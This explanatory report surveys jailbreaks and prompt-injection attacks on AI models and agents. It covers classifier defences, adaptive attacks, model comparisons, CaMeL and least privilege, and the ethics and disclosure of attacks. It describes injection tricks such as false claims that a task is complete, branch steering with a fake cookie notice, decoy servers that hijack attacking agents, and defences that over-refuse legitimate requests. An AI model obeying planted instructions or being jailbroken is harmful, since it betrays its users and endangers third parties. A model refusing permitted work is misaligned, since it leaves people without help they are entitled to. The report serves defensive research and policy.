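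The final system screens every exchange with the probe and adds a larger classifier for suspicious ones. Cunningham and colleagues report that it uses one fortieth as much compute as the exchange classifier. In a trial on real traffic, where the system flagged exchanges but did not block them, it flagged 0.05%. The 2025 system, by comparison, increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points. In more than 1,700 hours of attacks, nobody found a method that got the model to answer all eight questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would.

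The tests covered only weapons questions, so they don't show how well the approach would stop an agent from committing fraud or harassment. The approach can also fail on weapons questions. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute have evaded deployed classifiers using automated search, and when Zhu and colleagues ran the same attack on three Claude models, 92% to 100% of their harmful biology requests got past the classifier.

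### Adaptive attacks

A defender has to choose a defence before the attacker chooses an attack. Suppose a company trains a filter on every published jailbreak and then tests it on the same collection. The filter may score almost perfectly, but the people who wrote those jailbreaks didn't know about the filter. A later attacker can send it different wordings, see which ones pass and improve them. A defence therefore needs testing with adaptive attacks, which people or programs design to beat that particular defence.

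*The Attacker Moves Second*, published in October 2025 by Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and others, shows how much adapting attacks to a defence can change a test's result. The researchers, who included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, retested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Some defences added protective wording to the prompt, some retrained the model, and others used filters or hidden checks. The researchers adapted general search methods, including gradient search and reinforcement learning, to each defence. They also ran a competition with more than 500 human attackers.

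Most of the 12 defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The researchers gave their attackers plenty of computing power and allowed many attempts, which a real service might not. They also didn't test Constitutional Classifiers, so the result doesn't apply directly to Anthropic's system. Like CAISI's hijacking tests, the study shows that a low attack success rate is weak evidence that a defence works unless somebody competent has tried to beat it. Anthropic's paid tests meet this condition better than a fixed list of prompts would, because the participants could learn from each failure.

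### The cost of refusing too much

Mia and colleagues also compared 16 defences on Qwen3.5-4B and Llama-3.1-8B. They used ready-made attacks, so an attacker who adapts to the defences may succeed more often than they measured. Their results are more useful for showing the drawbacks of protection. The main test used 200 plainly harmful requests and 250 harmless ones.

A filter called Prompt Guard blocked every harmful request, but it also blocked every harmless one, possibly because of how it was set up. Reporting only its 0% attack success rate would have made it look like the best defence in the study.

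Self-Reminder, which adds a short safety instruction to the prompt, did much better on Qwen3.5-4B. It lowered the success rate of plain harmful requests from 3.67% to 1.01% (from about seven requests to two). Refusals of harmless requests rose from 2.4% to 4.8% (from 6 to 12).

On Llama-3.1-8B, the same reminder prevented about one more harmful answer but caused 35 more refusals of harmless requests, raising over-refusal from 8% to 22%. Against nine actual jailbreaks, however, it reduced the average attack success rate from 34% to 6.4%. Whether the reminder is worthwhile therefore depends partly on how many users are attackers. In an office assistant that almost nobody tries to jailbreak, it would mostly make the model refuse legitimate questions.

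Other defences made the system slower or its answers worse. SmoothLLM, which checks several randomly altered versions of a request, raised Qwen's average response time from 72 seconds to 825. Rewording each request before passing it to Llama stopped nearly all of the nine jailbreaks, but Llama's usefulness score on harmless requests fell from 76% to 47%. Rewording also let through more of the plainly harmful requests, perhaps because it removed some of the signs of harm.

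The agent with no added defence ranked in the top three for both models when security, usefulness and efficiency were weighted equally. The test favoured this agent because it used plain harmful requests, most of which the models already refused. The result is still a reasonable warning against adding a defence just because it improves one measure. An agent may also run a defence's check at every step, so a delay that is tolerable in a chat can become serious in a long task.

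### Differences between developers

In February 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 had failed to block any of 50 common jailbreak prompts in a test by Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania. *Security Stress Test*, published by FAR.AI in May 2026, suggests that R1's successors improved mostly on direct requests. DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused every direct request for help with weapons, cyberattacks or terrorism, but three jailbreaks succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every subject tested.

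One of the three was a jailbreak posted on social media for an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.2. It worked on the new model without changes and took about 15 minutes. The jailbroken model kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and programming. A company can't block every new attack, but it can test a new model on attacks already published for the old one.

DeepSeek also releases its models' weights, which makes lasting protection much harder. Anyone with a copy of an open-weight model can remove its safety training and run it without the company's other safeguards. *Illusory Safety* (2025) found that fine-tuning could remove the safeguards of a version of DeepSeek R1, and of GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which customers could fine-tune through the companies' own services. A company can close or restrict such a service, but it can't recall a file that thousands of people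 have downloaded, so a jailbreak that works on a released copy will keep working.

Open weights don't fully explain DeepSeek-V4-Pro's failures. FAR.AI carried out all three attacks through DeepSeek's official service, where the company could have added classifiers.

Closed models also differ widely in how well they resist jailbreaking. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 techniques, mostly from public sources, and combined them into 1,500 attacks. A program chose 1,000 at random, and an experienced attacker designed the other 500. They called an attack universal if it worked on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five fields: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats.

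| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

The figures in the last column are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software, so they are better for comparing models than for estimating a criminal's budget. The $14,000 figure, from *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), is a statistical lower limit because the researchers found no universal jailbreak for either model. The numbers for Grok and Gemini are probably too low, because the automated judges missed 23.6% of real jailbreaks and wrongly flagged only 2.3% of failed attempts. Timm and colleagues didn't check whether the harmful answers were correct.

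A newer model isn't always safer. Experts found ten universal jailbreaks for biology in Grok 4.3 and none in Grok 4.5, but the random search found more in the newer model overall. Timm and colleagues attribute the strongest results to more than a year of work on layered defences. They recommend checking the model's reasoning and internal activations as well as its inputs and outputs, so that an attack that gets past one check may still be caught by another.

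The leaderboard's test did not include adaptive attacks or agents. Its two results of zero therefore don't conflict with the successful attacks on Anthropic's classifiers, which used methods the leaderboard left out.

### Has jailbreaking become harder?

Jailbreaking has clearly become harder at the best-protected companies, at least for requests about weapons. In 2023, a prompt copied from a forum was often enough to jailbreak a model. In Anthropic's later tests, the people who found universal jailbreaks for the older pair of classifiers reported spending an average of 27 hours, and the only person to find one for the exchange classifier reported spending 100 hours.

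Attackers in those tests also needed tens of thousands of queries for each serious breach, and a commercial service that monitors its accounts could close an attacker's account long before it sent that many. A classifier that only slows attackers down can therefore be more useful than its breach rate suggests, unless they have many accounts.

Determined attackers have kept succeeding. People found universal jailbreaks for the older classifiers and for the exchange classifier. For the two-stage system, nobody in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak that produced answers as detailed as an unprotected model's, but expert attackers outside the programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools. Once someone has found a universal jailbreak, others can copy it with almost no effort until the developer fixes it, so an expert's work could help novices who would have given up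 on finding one themselves.

The two readings are compatible if they apply to different attackers. The strongest safeguards probably stop most casual users and many criminals with little skill or patience. There is much less reason to expect them to stop a well-funded team, which can pay for experts and automated searches. Even an unskilled attacker can avoid the strongest safeguards by choosing a less protected model from another company. FAR.AI estimates that finding a universal jailbreak that got Grok 4.5 to help with cyberattacks cost $24.

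## What stops outsiders from hijacking an agent?

When an outsider hijacks an agent, the user is the victim, so a defender can build the system around the user's request. This doesn't work against jailbreaks, because the user's request is itself the attack. To prevent hijacking, developers train models to give outsiders' text less authority, they filter that text, and they limit what an agent can do after reading it. Hijacks of the leading models have become much rarer, but training can't guarantee that a model will resist every attack. Limits enforced outside the model can rule out some kinds of hijack, though they also stop the agent from finishing some legitimate tasks.

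Refusal, the usual response to a jailbreak, works badly against hijacking. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *PIPETTE* that an agent under attack has to ignore the planted text and still use the rest of the document. If a user asks for a summary of a supplier's email and the agent stops because the email contains a planted command, the attack fails but the user gets no summary. A useful test therefore reports how many attacks succeed and how many of the user's tasks the agent completes with and without an attack.

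### Ranking instructions by source

*The Instruction Hierarchy*, published in April 2024 by Eric Wallace and others at OpenAI, describes how to train a model to rank instructions by their source. The system prompt comes first, then the user's messages, then text that tools return. The researchers placed conflicting instructions in lower-ranked text and trained the model to answer as if it had never seen them. It could still follow a lower-ranked instruction that agreed with the higher ones, such as a user's request for an answer in Spanish.

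A model learns this ranking from examples, so it can misapply the ranking. OpenAI trained the ranking into gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from August 2025. He and colleagues tested that model on AgentDojo, which simulates office, travel, chat and banking tasks. Pre-written attacks succeeded 47.3% of the time, and a program that could rewrite its attack up to 248 times succeeded in 37 of 40 cases. Larger models from 2026 resist attacks far better, as the results for Claude Opus 5 show, but their developers don't publish how much of the improvement comes from the ranking.

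### Markers and detectors

An operator who can't retrain a model can still change what it reads. Spotlighting puts special markers around everything that tools return, and sandwiching repeats the user's request after each tool result. Detectors such as PromptGuard and PIGuard are separate classifiers that look for planted instructions. He et al. compared these defenses on Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, using five kinds of pre-written attack.

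| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | User tasks completed under attack | User tasks completed without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 44.5% | 61.9% |
| Spotlighting | 29.1% | 43.3% | 57.7% |
| Sandwiching | 17.1% | 49.1% | 60.8% |
| PromptGuard | 10.3% | 25.5% | 63.9% |
| PIGuard | 3.3% | 33.8% | 63.9% |

The detectors stopped more attacks than the markers did, but the agent completed fewer tasks, because these detectors discard a whole document when they find something suspicious in it. *Indirect Prompt Injections* shows a similar effect in an older model, GPT-4o. In that 2025 comparison, a detector cut the share of tasks completed under attack from 60.9% to 32.0%, while repeating the user's request raised it to 69.9%. Some of the failures result from the benchmark's design. In one AgentDojo case, the planted text replaces the bill that the user wants to pay, so the agent could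 not finish the task under any defence.

David C warns against filters that block known phrases, because attackers can rephrase an attack in endless ways. Detectors also tend to miss forged facts like those Choi and colleagues used.

### Retraining on successful attacks

Developers also attack their own agents before release, collect the injections that work and retrain the agents on them. He et al. tested whether a larger collection produces a safer agent, using two published attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer. Both tools use reinforcement learning to train a model that writes injections.

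They ran both tools against Qwen3-4B on 560 practice cases. PISmith hijacked the agent in 68.75% of the cases and collected 7,132 working injections. RL-Hammer hijacked it in 33.39% and collected 4,282. The researchers retrained one copy of the model on each collection, then tried three unfamiliar attacks on both copies in 40 AgentDojo cases. The most successful attack hijacked the copy trained on PISmith's larger collection in 19 cases and the other copy in 11.

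With only 40 cases, a gap of eight could be due to chance. The researchers repeated the comparison with a second model and a second training method. PISmith's collection produced the weaker agent in three of the four comparisons, but the gaps after the first comparison were only one or two cases. The 40 cases were also unusually hard to defend. Zorz (2026) notes in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that the team picked cases where simple attacks had already worked against an unprotected Qwen3-4B.

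The researchers say this happens because the tools keep reusing a few tricks. Once a tool has hijacked the agent by claiming the user's task is already finished, it earns more reward by applying the same trick to other tasks than by looking for a new one. Both tools have features meant to encourage variety, but these respond to differences in wording. RL-Hammer's developers reported that their tool satisfied its variety measure by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. An agent retrained on thousands of such rewordings may learn to resist one trick but remain vulnerable to the rest.

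PIPETTE, the researchers' own system, rewards new tricks instead. A language model describes how each successful injection misled the agent, and a program reduces these descriptions to a list of basic techniques. The attack tool then earns an extra reward for each injection:

extra reward = s × (1 − e)

Here s is 1 if the injection worked and 0 if it failed, and e measures, from 0 to 1, how fully known techniques explain it. A successful injection that rewords an old trick, with e = 0.9, earns 0.1, while a successful new one with e = 0.2 earns 0.8.

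The second half of PIPETTE retrains the agent. Before each action, the agent checks whether the latest tool result contains an attempt to redirect it and whether its planned action serves the user's request. It earns the main training reward only if it finishes the user's task without carrying out the attacker's, so it can't earn that reward by stopping whenever something looks odd. Training also compares how likely each word of the agent's output would be under an instruction to ignore the injection and under an instruction to obey it, which helps identify the words that led it to follow the injection.

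Pre-written attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time, on average, against the retrained Qwen3-4B. Without an attack, the retrained agent completed 65.0% of tasks, slightly more than the original's 61.9%. Attackers that could rewrite their injections about 250 times succeeded in at most four of 40 cases against each of three other models, including gpt-oss-20b.

These are good results for small models, but they don't show why PIPETTE works. Its collection of 8,299 injections was both larger and more varied than PISmith's, and nobody has checked its measure of variety against human judgement. A stronger adaptive attack might also do better, since the attackers used a model with only 4 billion parameters and had no instructions for beating PIPETTE in particular.

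### CaMeL, step by step

In March 2025 Edoardo Debenedetti and others at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich proposed a defence that doesn't depend on the model recognising an attack. Their system, CaMeL, decides what to do before it reads any outsider's text. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains it with a user who asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting. The user adds that Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. CaMeL handles the request as follows:

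1. A "privileged" model reads the user's request and nothing else. It writes a short program to fetch the notes, extract the document's name and Bob's address, fetch the document and send it.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software and not a language model, runs the program. It fetches the notes and labels them with their source and the people allowed to read them.
3. A "quarantined" model reads the notes and extracts the name and the address. This model has no tools. The interpreter stores its answers without showing them to the privileged model.
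4. The interpreter labels both answers as coming from the notes, then fetches the document, which gets labels of its own.
5. Before sending anything, the interpreter checks a rule, for example that mail may go only to trusted recipients. If Bob's address is on the user's trusted list, the document goes out. If not, the interpreter can ask the user.

Suppose somebody has written in the notes that the assistant should send the payroll file to an outside address. The privileged model never reads the notes, so this instruction can't make it add that step to the program, just as input to a parameterised query can't change the query's structure.

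The planted line could still cause the quarantined model to give the outsider's address as Bob's. Willison had proposed splitting the work between two models in April 2023, and CaMeL's developers found this gap in his design. CaMeL closes the gap with the labels and the rule in step 5, because the outsider's address isn't on the trusted list.

Labels have to survive when a program combines data. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes the two that matter here, a value's sources and its permitted readers. If the program computes c from a and b, the labels combine like this:

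- sources(c) = sources(a) ∪ sources(b)
- readers(c) = readers(a) ∩ readers(b)

A value computed from two inputs keeps every source of both, but only people allowed to read both inputs may read it. For example, an email that mixes a public timetable with a salary table can go only to people allowed to see the salaries.

### What CaMeL costs

CaMeL's developers reported that it completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. Other researchers reran it and found performance losses ranging from slight to severe. He et al. compared it with an undefended agent. *SecureClaw* (2026) compared it with two rival defences, Progent and the paper's own SecureClaw. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) tested it on AgentDojo's banking tasks with and without its rules.

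| Test | Tasks completed by the comparison agent | Tasks completed by CaMeL |
|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | 60 of 97 (no defence) | 56 of 97 |
| *SecureClaw* | 59 of 97 (SecureClaw; Progent completed the same number) | 29 of 97 |
| Garby and colleagues, GPT-5.2 | 32 of 48 (CaMeL without rules) | 18 of 48 |
| Garby and colleagues, MiMo-v2.5 | 34 of 48 (CaMeL without rules) | 18 of 48 |

Nearly all attacks failed in these tests. None of the 629 attacks in the *SecureClaw* comparison succeeded, and none succeeded in the runs that Garby and colleagues completed with the rules on. In tests by He and colleagues, an average of 1.7% of attacks succeeded.

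Garby and colleagues also separated the effects of the plan and the rules. In 97 of their 144 pairings of a task with an attack, the attacker needed an action that the user's task would never involve, such as a payment when the user had asked for a summary of recent transactions. Fixing the plan in advance generally stops these attacks without any rules. The rules matter in the other 47 pairings, where the plan already includes an action that the attacker could misuse. Adding the rules reduced the number of completed tasks by almost half.

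*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) expects CaMeL to complete more tasks as models get better at planning and writing code. This seems likely for tasks that fail because of a poor plan, but a better planner still can't complete a task that the rules forbid. With the rules on, GPT-5.2 and MiMo-v2.5 both completed exactly 18 of 48 tasks, which suggests that the rules, not the models, were the limit. CaMeL also takes longer to run than simple filters, as *ToolFence* (2026) found, partly because it writes a whole program where an ordinary agent writes one tool call.

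### Limiting what an agent can reach

An operator can limit the damage from a hijack without a system as elaborate as CaMeL. The operator can use Willison's "lethal trifecta" (private data, malicious text and a way to send data out) as a checklist, because removing any one of the three prevents data theft. For example, a research agent that reads the open web can't leak private files if it has no access to them.

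The route by which data leaves an agent can be hard to spot. EchoLeak used an image, so an operator has to consider links, images and error reports as well as tools designed to send data.

Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", which Willison discussed in November 2025, extends the checklist to other kinds of damage. Within one session, an unsupervised agent should do no more than two of three things: process untrustworthy input, access private data or sensitive systems, and change things or communicate with the outside world. A mail assistant that reads strangers' messages, searches the inbox and sends replies does all three, so a person should approve its actions.

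The rule is easy to apply, but an agent that follows it can still do harm. For example, a coding agent that reads strangers' comments and can publish new versions of a popular program, but has no private data, meets only two of the three conditions. A hijacker could still use it to send malicious code to everyone who installs the update.

Both checklists apply an older security principle, least privilege, which means giving a program only the access it needs for its task. David C recommends a version from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. For example, a model that has just read a stranger's email shouldn't be allowed to send mail from the user's account, because the stranger isn't allowed to.

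Applied strictly, this would block Willison's own example of a useful assistant, which reads an airline's message and forwards the flight number to the user's partner, because the airline has no right to send mail as the user. CaMeL can allow the task because it fixes the forwarding step before any model reads the airline's message.

Tool policies are a less strict form of least privilege. Progent, for example, adjusts which tools an agent may use as a task proceeds. It completed twice as many tasks as CaMeL in the *SecureClaw* comparison, though it let some attacks through. Such policies get harder to write as the number of tools grows. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025), by researchers from IBM, Google, Microsoft and elsewhere, goes further and recommends designs that deliberately prevent an agent from solving arbitrary tasks, as Willison's summary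 explains. This restriction suits a customer service agent with a handful of permitted actions but is a poor fit for an assistant sold as able to do anything.

### Asking the user

Software can pause before a payment, a deletion or a message to a new address, and ask the user to approve it.

Asking the user for approval stops working once approval becomes routine. Suppose an agent asks 40 times each working day. Over a year the user answers about 10,000 requests, of which perhaps one comes from an attacker. After approving thousands of harmless requests, she is used to saying yes. CaMeL's developers list this "user fatigue" among their system's limitations. Willison adds that even experts lapse, citing the security researcher Troy Hunt, who fell for a phishing email when he was jetlagged.

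Asking users fewer and better questions would help. CaMeL can send mail to a known colleague without asking, and ask only when the address is unfamiliar. The question also has to show what will happen, which Anthropic's browser agent failed to do when Choi and colleagues attacked it with a forged button.

### Can design guarantee what training cannot?

Willison welcomed CaMeL as the first defence he had seen that claimed strong guarantees and didn't simply add more AI. He considers a detector that catches 99% of attacks a failure, because attackers will look for the other 1%. But CaMeL's guarantee doesn't ensure that the agent will do what the user wants.

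CaMeL relies on several assumptions. The user's request must be trustworthy, so CaMeL offers no protection if the user is the attacker or pastes an attacker's text into the request. Somebody must write correct rules and keep them up to date. The labels must be accurate, and the interpreter must apply them without mistakes.

Garby and colleagues found mistakes of this last kind. A program can reveal a secret through a step it skips. Suppose a variable starts as "rich", and the program changes it to "not rich" only if the account balance is low. CaMeL labels the variable as secret when the change happens, but not when the program skips it. If the balance is high, the variable keeps its public label, and a later step can email its value to anyone. CaMeL also lets the privileged model try again after an error, in a loop the labels don't cover. Whether a rule blocked the last attempt can reveal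 a little about secret data, and many attempts can reveal a lot.

Such flaws can be repaired. Garby and colleagues built an interpreter and used proof-checking software to prove that it tracks labels correctly. Their agent can also declare in its plan, before it reads any outside data, that it will treat certain data as trustworthy. With this option, it completed 36 of 48 banking tasks using GPT-5.2, twice as many as CaMeL with its rules on. Only two of 1,296 attacked runs across three models ended in a hijack.

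In both successful hijacks, the user had told the agent to follow the payment instructions in a file, and the attacker replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. No label can settle this case, because the user did ask the agent to obey the file, and a rule strict enough to stop the attack would also stop the legitimate payment. Garby and colleagues note that CaMeL's developers had encountered the same case and excluded it from the attacks their system is meant to stop.

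Corrupted data can also do harm in less obvious ways. If someone changes the document's name in the meeting notes, Bob may receive the wrong file, which breaks no rule as long as he is allowed to read that file. An agent that summarises false reviews will produce a false summary. Both cases are related to the agent data injection that Choi and colleagues described.

The problem is worse for agents that operate a computer through its screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the privileged model write a plan with branches for everything the agent might encounter, such as a login page or a cookie notice. These plans averaged 41 tool calls, compared with about five for CaMeL on AgentDojo. The agent retained at most 57% of the performance of leading models on a test of computer tasks.

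An attacker couldn't add a new action to these plans but could influence which branch the agent took. In one attack, an advertisement contained a fake cookie notice. The plan told the agent to dismiss cookie notices, so the agent clicked the advertisement and landed on the attacker's website. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. They had left out CaMeL's rules about data, which are hard to apply to a screen because a click can do anything from close a window to delete a file.

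Planning in advance also fails when the agent can't know the steps until it starts. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, found that only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan along the way. They wrote 60 tasks that all do, each with at least one helpful instruction in the material the agent has to read. For example, a checkout page might have an instruction to log in first, and an agent that ignores every instruction it finds won't complete the purchase.

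Almost all of the ten defences tested either let too many attacks through or blocked too much legitimate work. CaMeL lost much of its usefulness because it depends on its first plan. Detectors also did badly, and some cut the share of completed tasks to nearly zero because they couldn't distinguish helpful instructions from planted ones. Li and colleagues add that the same sentence can be trustworthy in a shop's own menu and suspicious in a customer's review, so a defence has to consider both an instruction's content and where it appears.

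Design can therefore guarantee, as training can't, that planted text won't add an action to a plan, as long as the plan doesn't let the text determine which actions to take. Design can't guarantee that the data are true, or distinguish a helpful instruction from a harmful one when the task requires following instructions. The agent then has to rely on the model's judgement, which better training can improve.

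### Positions on whether the problem can be solved

In November 2025 Anthropic wrote that no browser agent was immune to prompt injection and that even a 1% attack success rate was a meaningful risk. A month later, in a post about protecting its Atlas browser, OpenAI compared prompt injection to online scams and wrote that it was unlikely ever to be fully solved. Both companies have since reported more resistant models, but by their own standards this doesn't solve the problem.

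Google has invested in both fixed limits outside the model and trained defences. The CaMeL paper, with authors from Google DeepMind, says that prompt injection is not solved. Google's 2025 guide to agent security recommends combining the two approaches, saying that neither is sufficient alone.

David C, writing for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the most cautious advice of the four. He tells organisations to treat prompt injection as a risk that will remain whatever product they buy, and to be wary of any vendor that claims to stop it. He prioritises limiting what the system can do over trying to keep malicious text away from the model. He also recommends logging failed tool calls, since an attacker will probably need several attempts to perfect an attack. He says a language model may not be a good choice for a system where the remaining risk is unacceptable.

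## When is breaking a model legitimate, and should methods be published?

Breaking a model is easiest to justify when the people it could harm have agreed to it, or when it can't harm anyone. The technique is a poor guide to whether an attack is legitimate, since a fraudster, a website owner and a conference organiser can all hide the same kind of instruction in a document. Deciding whether to publish a method is harder, because publication informs developers and attackers at the same time, and developers can seldom fix a jailbreak as cleanly as programmers fix an ordinary bug. In June 2026 a disputed jailbreak report led Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 for nearly three weeks.

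### Consent and harm

| Case | Who agreed to it | Whose rule it breaks | Who bears the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| An author hides a request for praise in a paper | Only the author | The conference's | Competing authors and the paper's readers |
| A conference hides a test phrase in papers to catch AI-written reviews | The conference | The reviewer's instructions to an AI model | A reviewer who breaks a ban on AI, or an honest one whom the test wrongly accuses |
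| A job applicant hides a recommendation in a CV | Only the applicant | The employer's | Other applicants and the employer |
| A website owner tells AI agents to leave | The owner | The instructions of the agent's user | The user, who loses a summary |
| A company's decoy server misleads an attacking agent | The company | The attacker's instructions | The attacker, and sometimes the owner of a computer the attacker has taken over |
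| A user jailbreaks an agent to defraud someone | Only the user | The developer's | The victim |
| A researcher jailbreaks a model at the developer's request | The developer | Nobody's | Nobody, if the results stay private |
| A researcher does the same without permission | Only the researcher | The developer's | Usually nobody, unless the method leaks |
| A user gets a harmless answer that the model had refused | Only the user | The developer's | Nobody |

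Whether these cases are legitimate depends less on consent than on who is harmed and whether that person did something to cause the harm. An attacker never agrees to a decoy, but few people would object on the attacker's behalf.

### Hidden instructions with opposite aims

In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei reported finding hidden instructions for AI reviewers in 17 preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review. The lead authors came from 14 institutions in eight countries. The instructions, in white or tiny text, were to praise the paper or leave out its faults. One co-author, a professor at Waseda University in Tokyo, defended this as a way to counter lazy reviewers who use AI even though many conferences forbid it.

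That defence would be more convincing if the hidden text had exposed the lazy reviewers. A request for praise rewards the author at the expense of authors who didn't cheat. *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* (2025), by Vishisht Rao and others, describes a version that does expose lazy reviewers. The conference hides an instruction in each paper telling a model to include a chosen phrase in its review, such as a particular opening or a citation to an invented work. A reviewer who reads the paper normally won't see the instruction and is very unlikely to write the phrase by chance.

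The phrase has to be rare because a conference checks so many reviews. If each of 10,000 honest reviews had a one in 1,000 chance of containing its phrase by coincidence, the conference would falsely accuse about ten people. To keep the chance of any false accusation near 5%, the chance of a coincidence in each review would have to be about one in 200,000.

Some job applicants have hidden instructions in their CVs to sway the software that screens them. In October 2025 the New York Times reported an estimate by Greenhouse, a hiring platform, that about 1% of the CVs it handled in the first half of that year contained a hidden trick of this kind. The trick can harm other applicants as well as the employer, because a better candidate may miss an interview, even though an applicant might feel little duty of honesty to an employer who lets software read the applications.

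Website owners have a stronger claim to legitimacy, since they can decide what to offer visitors. Google's scan of the public web found hidden text meant to keep AI systems away. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* compares this scan with one by the security company Forcepoint, which found attempted fraud. One page contained the details of a PayPal transaction, with step-by-step instructions for agents that can make payments. Text on another was meant to steer an agent's payments to a donation link.

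People with any of these aims can hide text in the same ways, such as shrinking it to one pixel or putting it in a page's metadata, so a filter can't judge a page's purpose just from the fact that it hides text. If an agent obeys an instruction to leave, its user doesn't get a summary of the page. Some owners who want to stop agents from collecting their content go further and write instructions meant to trigger something destructive, but their right to turn visitors away doesn't include a right to damage visitors' computers.

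Defenders can use decoy servers with hidden instructions against attacking agents. *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (2024), by Dario Pasquini, Evgenios Kornaropoulos and Giuseppe Ateniese, presented Mantis, which imitates a vulnerable server and plants instructions in its replies. One version leads the attacking agent through an endless maze of fake files, wasting the attacker's time and money. Another tries to make the agent give the defender access to the attacker's computer. Mantis succeeded more than 95% of the time in the researchers' tests.

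The maze is easy to justify because it can trap only someone who has broken in. Taking over the attacker's computer is riskier because attackers often work from machines they have stolen access to. The defender might therefore break into another victim's computer, which would usually also be illegal.

Mantis also depends on the weakness that lets outsiders hijack ordinary assistants. If developers trained models to reliably ignore planted instructions, attackers' agents would ignore the decoys too.

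### Jailbreaking with and without permission

In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies describes two years of work by his team at the UK AI Security Institute with most leading laboratories, including tests of OpenAI's GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent. The team found jailbreaks for every frontier model it tested, although better safeguards had made this much harder. The team broke no rule, because the laboratories had agreed to the tests and could use the results.

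Independent researchers who probe a model for harmful outputs usually violate its developer's usage policy, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) point out in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*. Yet the public has good reason to want tests that no developer controls. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, for instance, compares the safeguards of four rival models under identical conditions, and readers would trust the ranking less if one of the four companies could veto it. Whether such a test endangers anyone depends mostly on what the researcher does with the prompts and answers afterwards.

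### "It's my computer"

Eric Hartford, a programmer who publishes models retrained to stop refusing, argued for users' control over their models in a well-known May 2023 post, *Uncensored Models*. "It's my computer, it should do what I want," he wrote. He compared a model to a toaster, a car and a knife, which their owners can use as they like. He also argued that the popular models reflect American values that many users don't share, that novelists need characters who do terrible things, and that curiosity about a dangerous subject is not a crime. He added that anyone who wants safety rules can build them on top of a model that has none.

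Hartford's ownership argument works best for the case he had in mind, a model that runs on the user's own machine. Someone who jailbreaks ChatGPT is using OpenAI's computers under terms they accepted. His other arguments don't depend on ownership, so they support the novelist, or a nurse who asks about fatal doses, even when the model is hosted. None of his arguments supports hijacking, because a hijacker overrides the owner's wishes.

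None of this gives a user authority over other people. A user who overrides a rule can accept the risk to himself, but he can't accept it for the pensioner whose savings his agent steals. She never agreed to it and probably doesn't know the agent exists. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members to jailbreak models for help with weapons and attack plans.

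Hartford's side could reply that the law punishes stabbings but still lets people buy knives. That is a reasonable answer when the harm is limited and the police can find the culprit. It is much weaker for a biological weapon, because punishing the culprit would not help the people killed by the weapon.

The third-party argument also has limits. It supports a safety rule only if the rule protects someone, and developers deliberately draw some rules too widely. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests to Fable 5 into four categories:

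- **Prohibited use**, such as writing ransomware or sabotaging a power plant. Anthropic intends to block all of it.
- **High-risk dual use**, such as breaking into a network to test its defences. Professionals do this work every day, but Anthropic blocks it until it has a better way to identify them.
- **Low-risk dual use**, such as finding weaknesses that other tools can already find. Anthropic intends to allow much of it but still blocks a large fraction.
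- **Benign use**, such as debugging and fixing known flaws. Anthropic means to allow this, though its classifiers sometimes block it by mistake.

Anthropic calls the extra blocking a "safety margin". Suppose a programmer jailbreaks Fable 5 so that it will look for a common type of flaw in her own code. She has broken a rule meant to protect other people without putting any of them at risk. The rule may still be sensible, because the classifier can't distinguish her from a thief who has copied the code, and a narrower rule would let more harmful requests through. Her case is a good argument for verified access, which would let her prove who she is, but not for removing the rule for everyone.

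### What publication gives each side

A researcher who publishes a jailbreak tells every affected developer at once, including companies whose models the researcher never tested. Operators learn that they need other protections, governments can check developers' safety claims, and other researchers can repeat the test.

Publishing a method also teaches it to attackers, and it most helps the ones who couldn't have found it themselves. A researcher can limit this by describing the weakness but leaving out the working prompt, much as Mindgard did with its attack on Kimi. But then nobody outside the company can check whether the attack works.

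If criminals already use a method, secrecy mainly leaves defenders uninformed. The researcher usually has no way of knowing whether they do.

Software companies handle this problem with an embargo. The researcher reports a bug privately, the company fixes it, and the researcher publishes after a few months at most. Aim Security followed roughly this order with EchoLeak.

An embargo works less well for a jailbreak than for a software bug. A programmer can often fix a bug by correcting particular lines of code, but a jailbreak exploits behaviour that the model learned across its whole training. The developer can retrain the model, which takes time and may change how it answers other requests, or train a classifier to recognise the attack, though reworded versions may still get through. Neither fix reaches copies of open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

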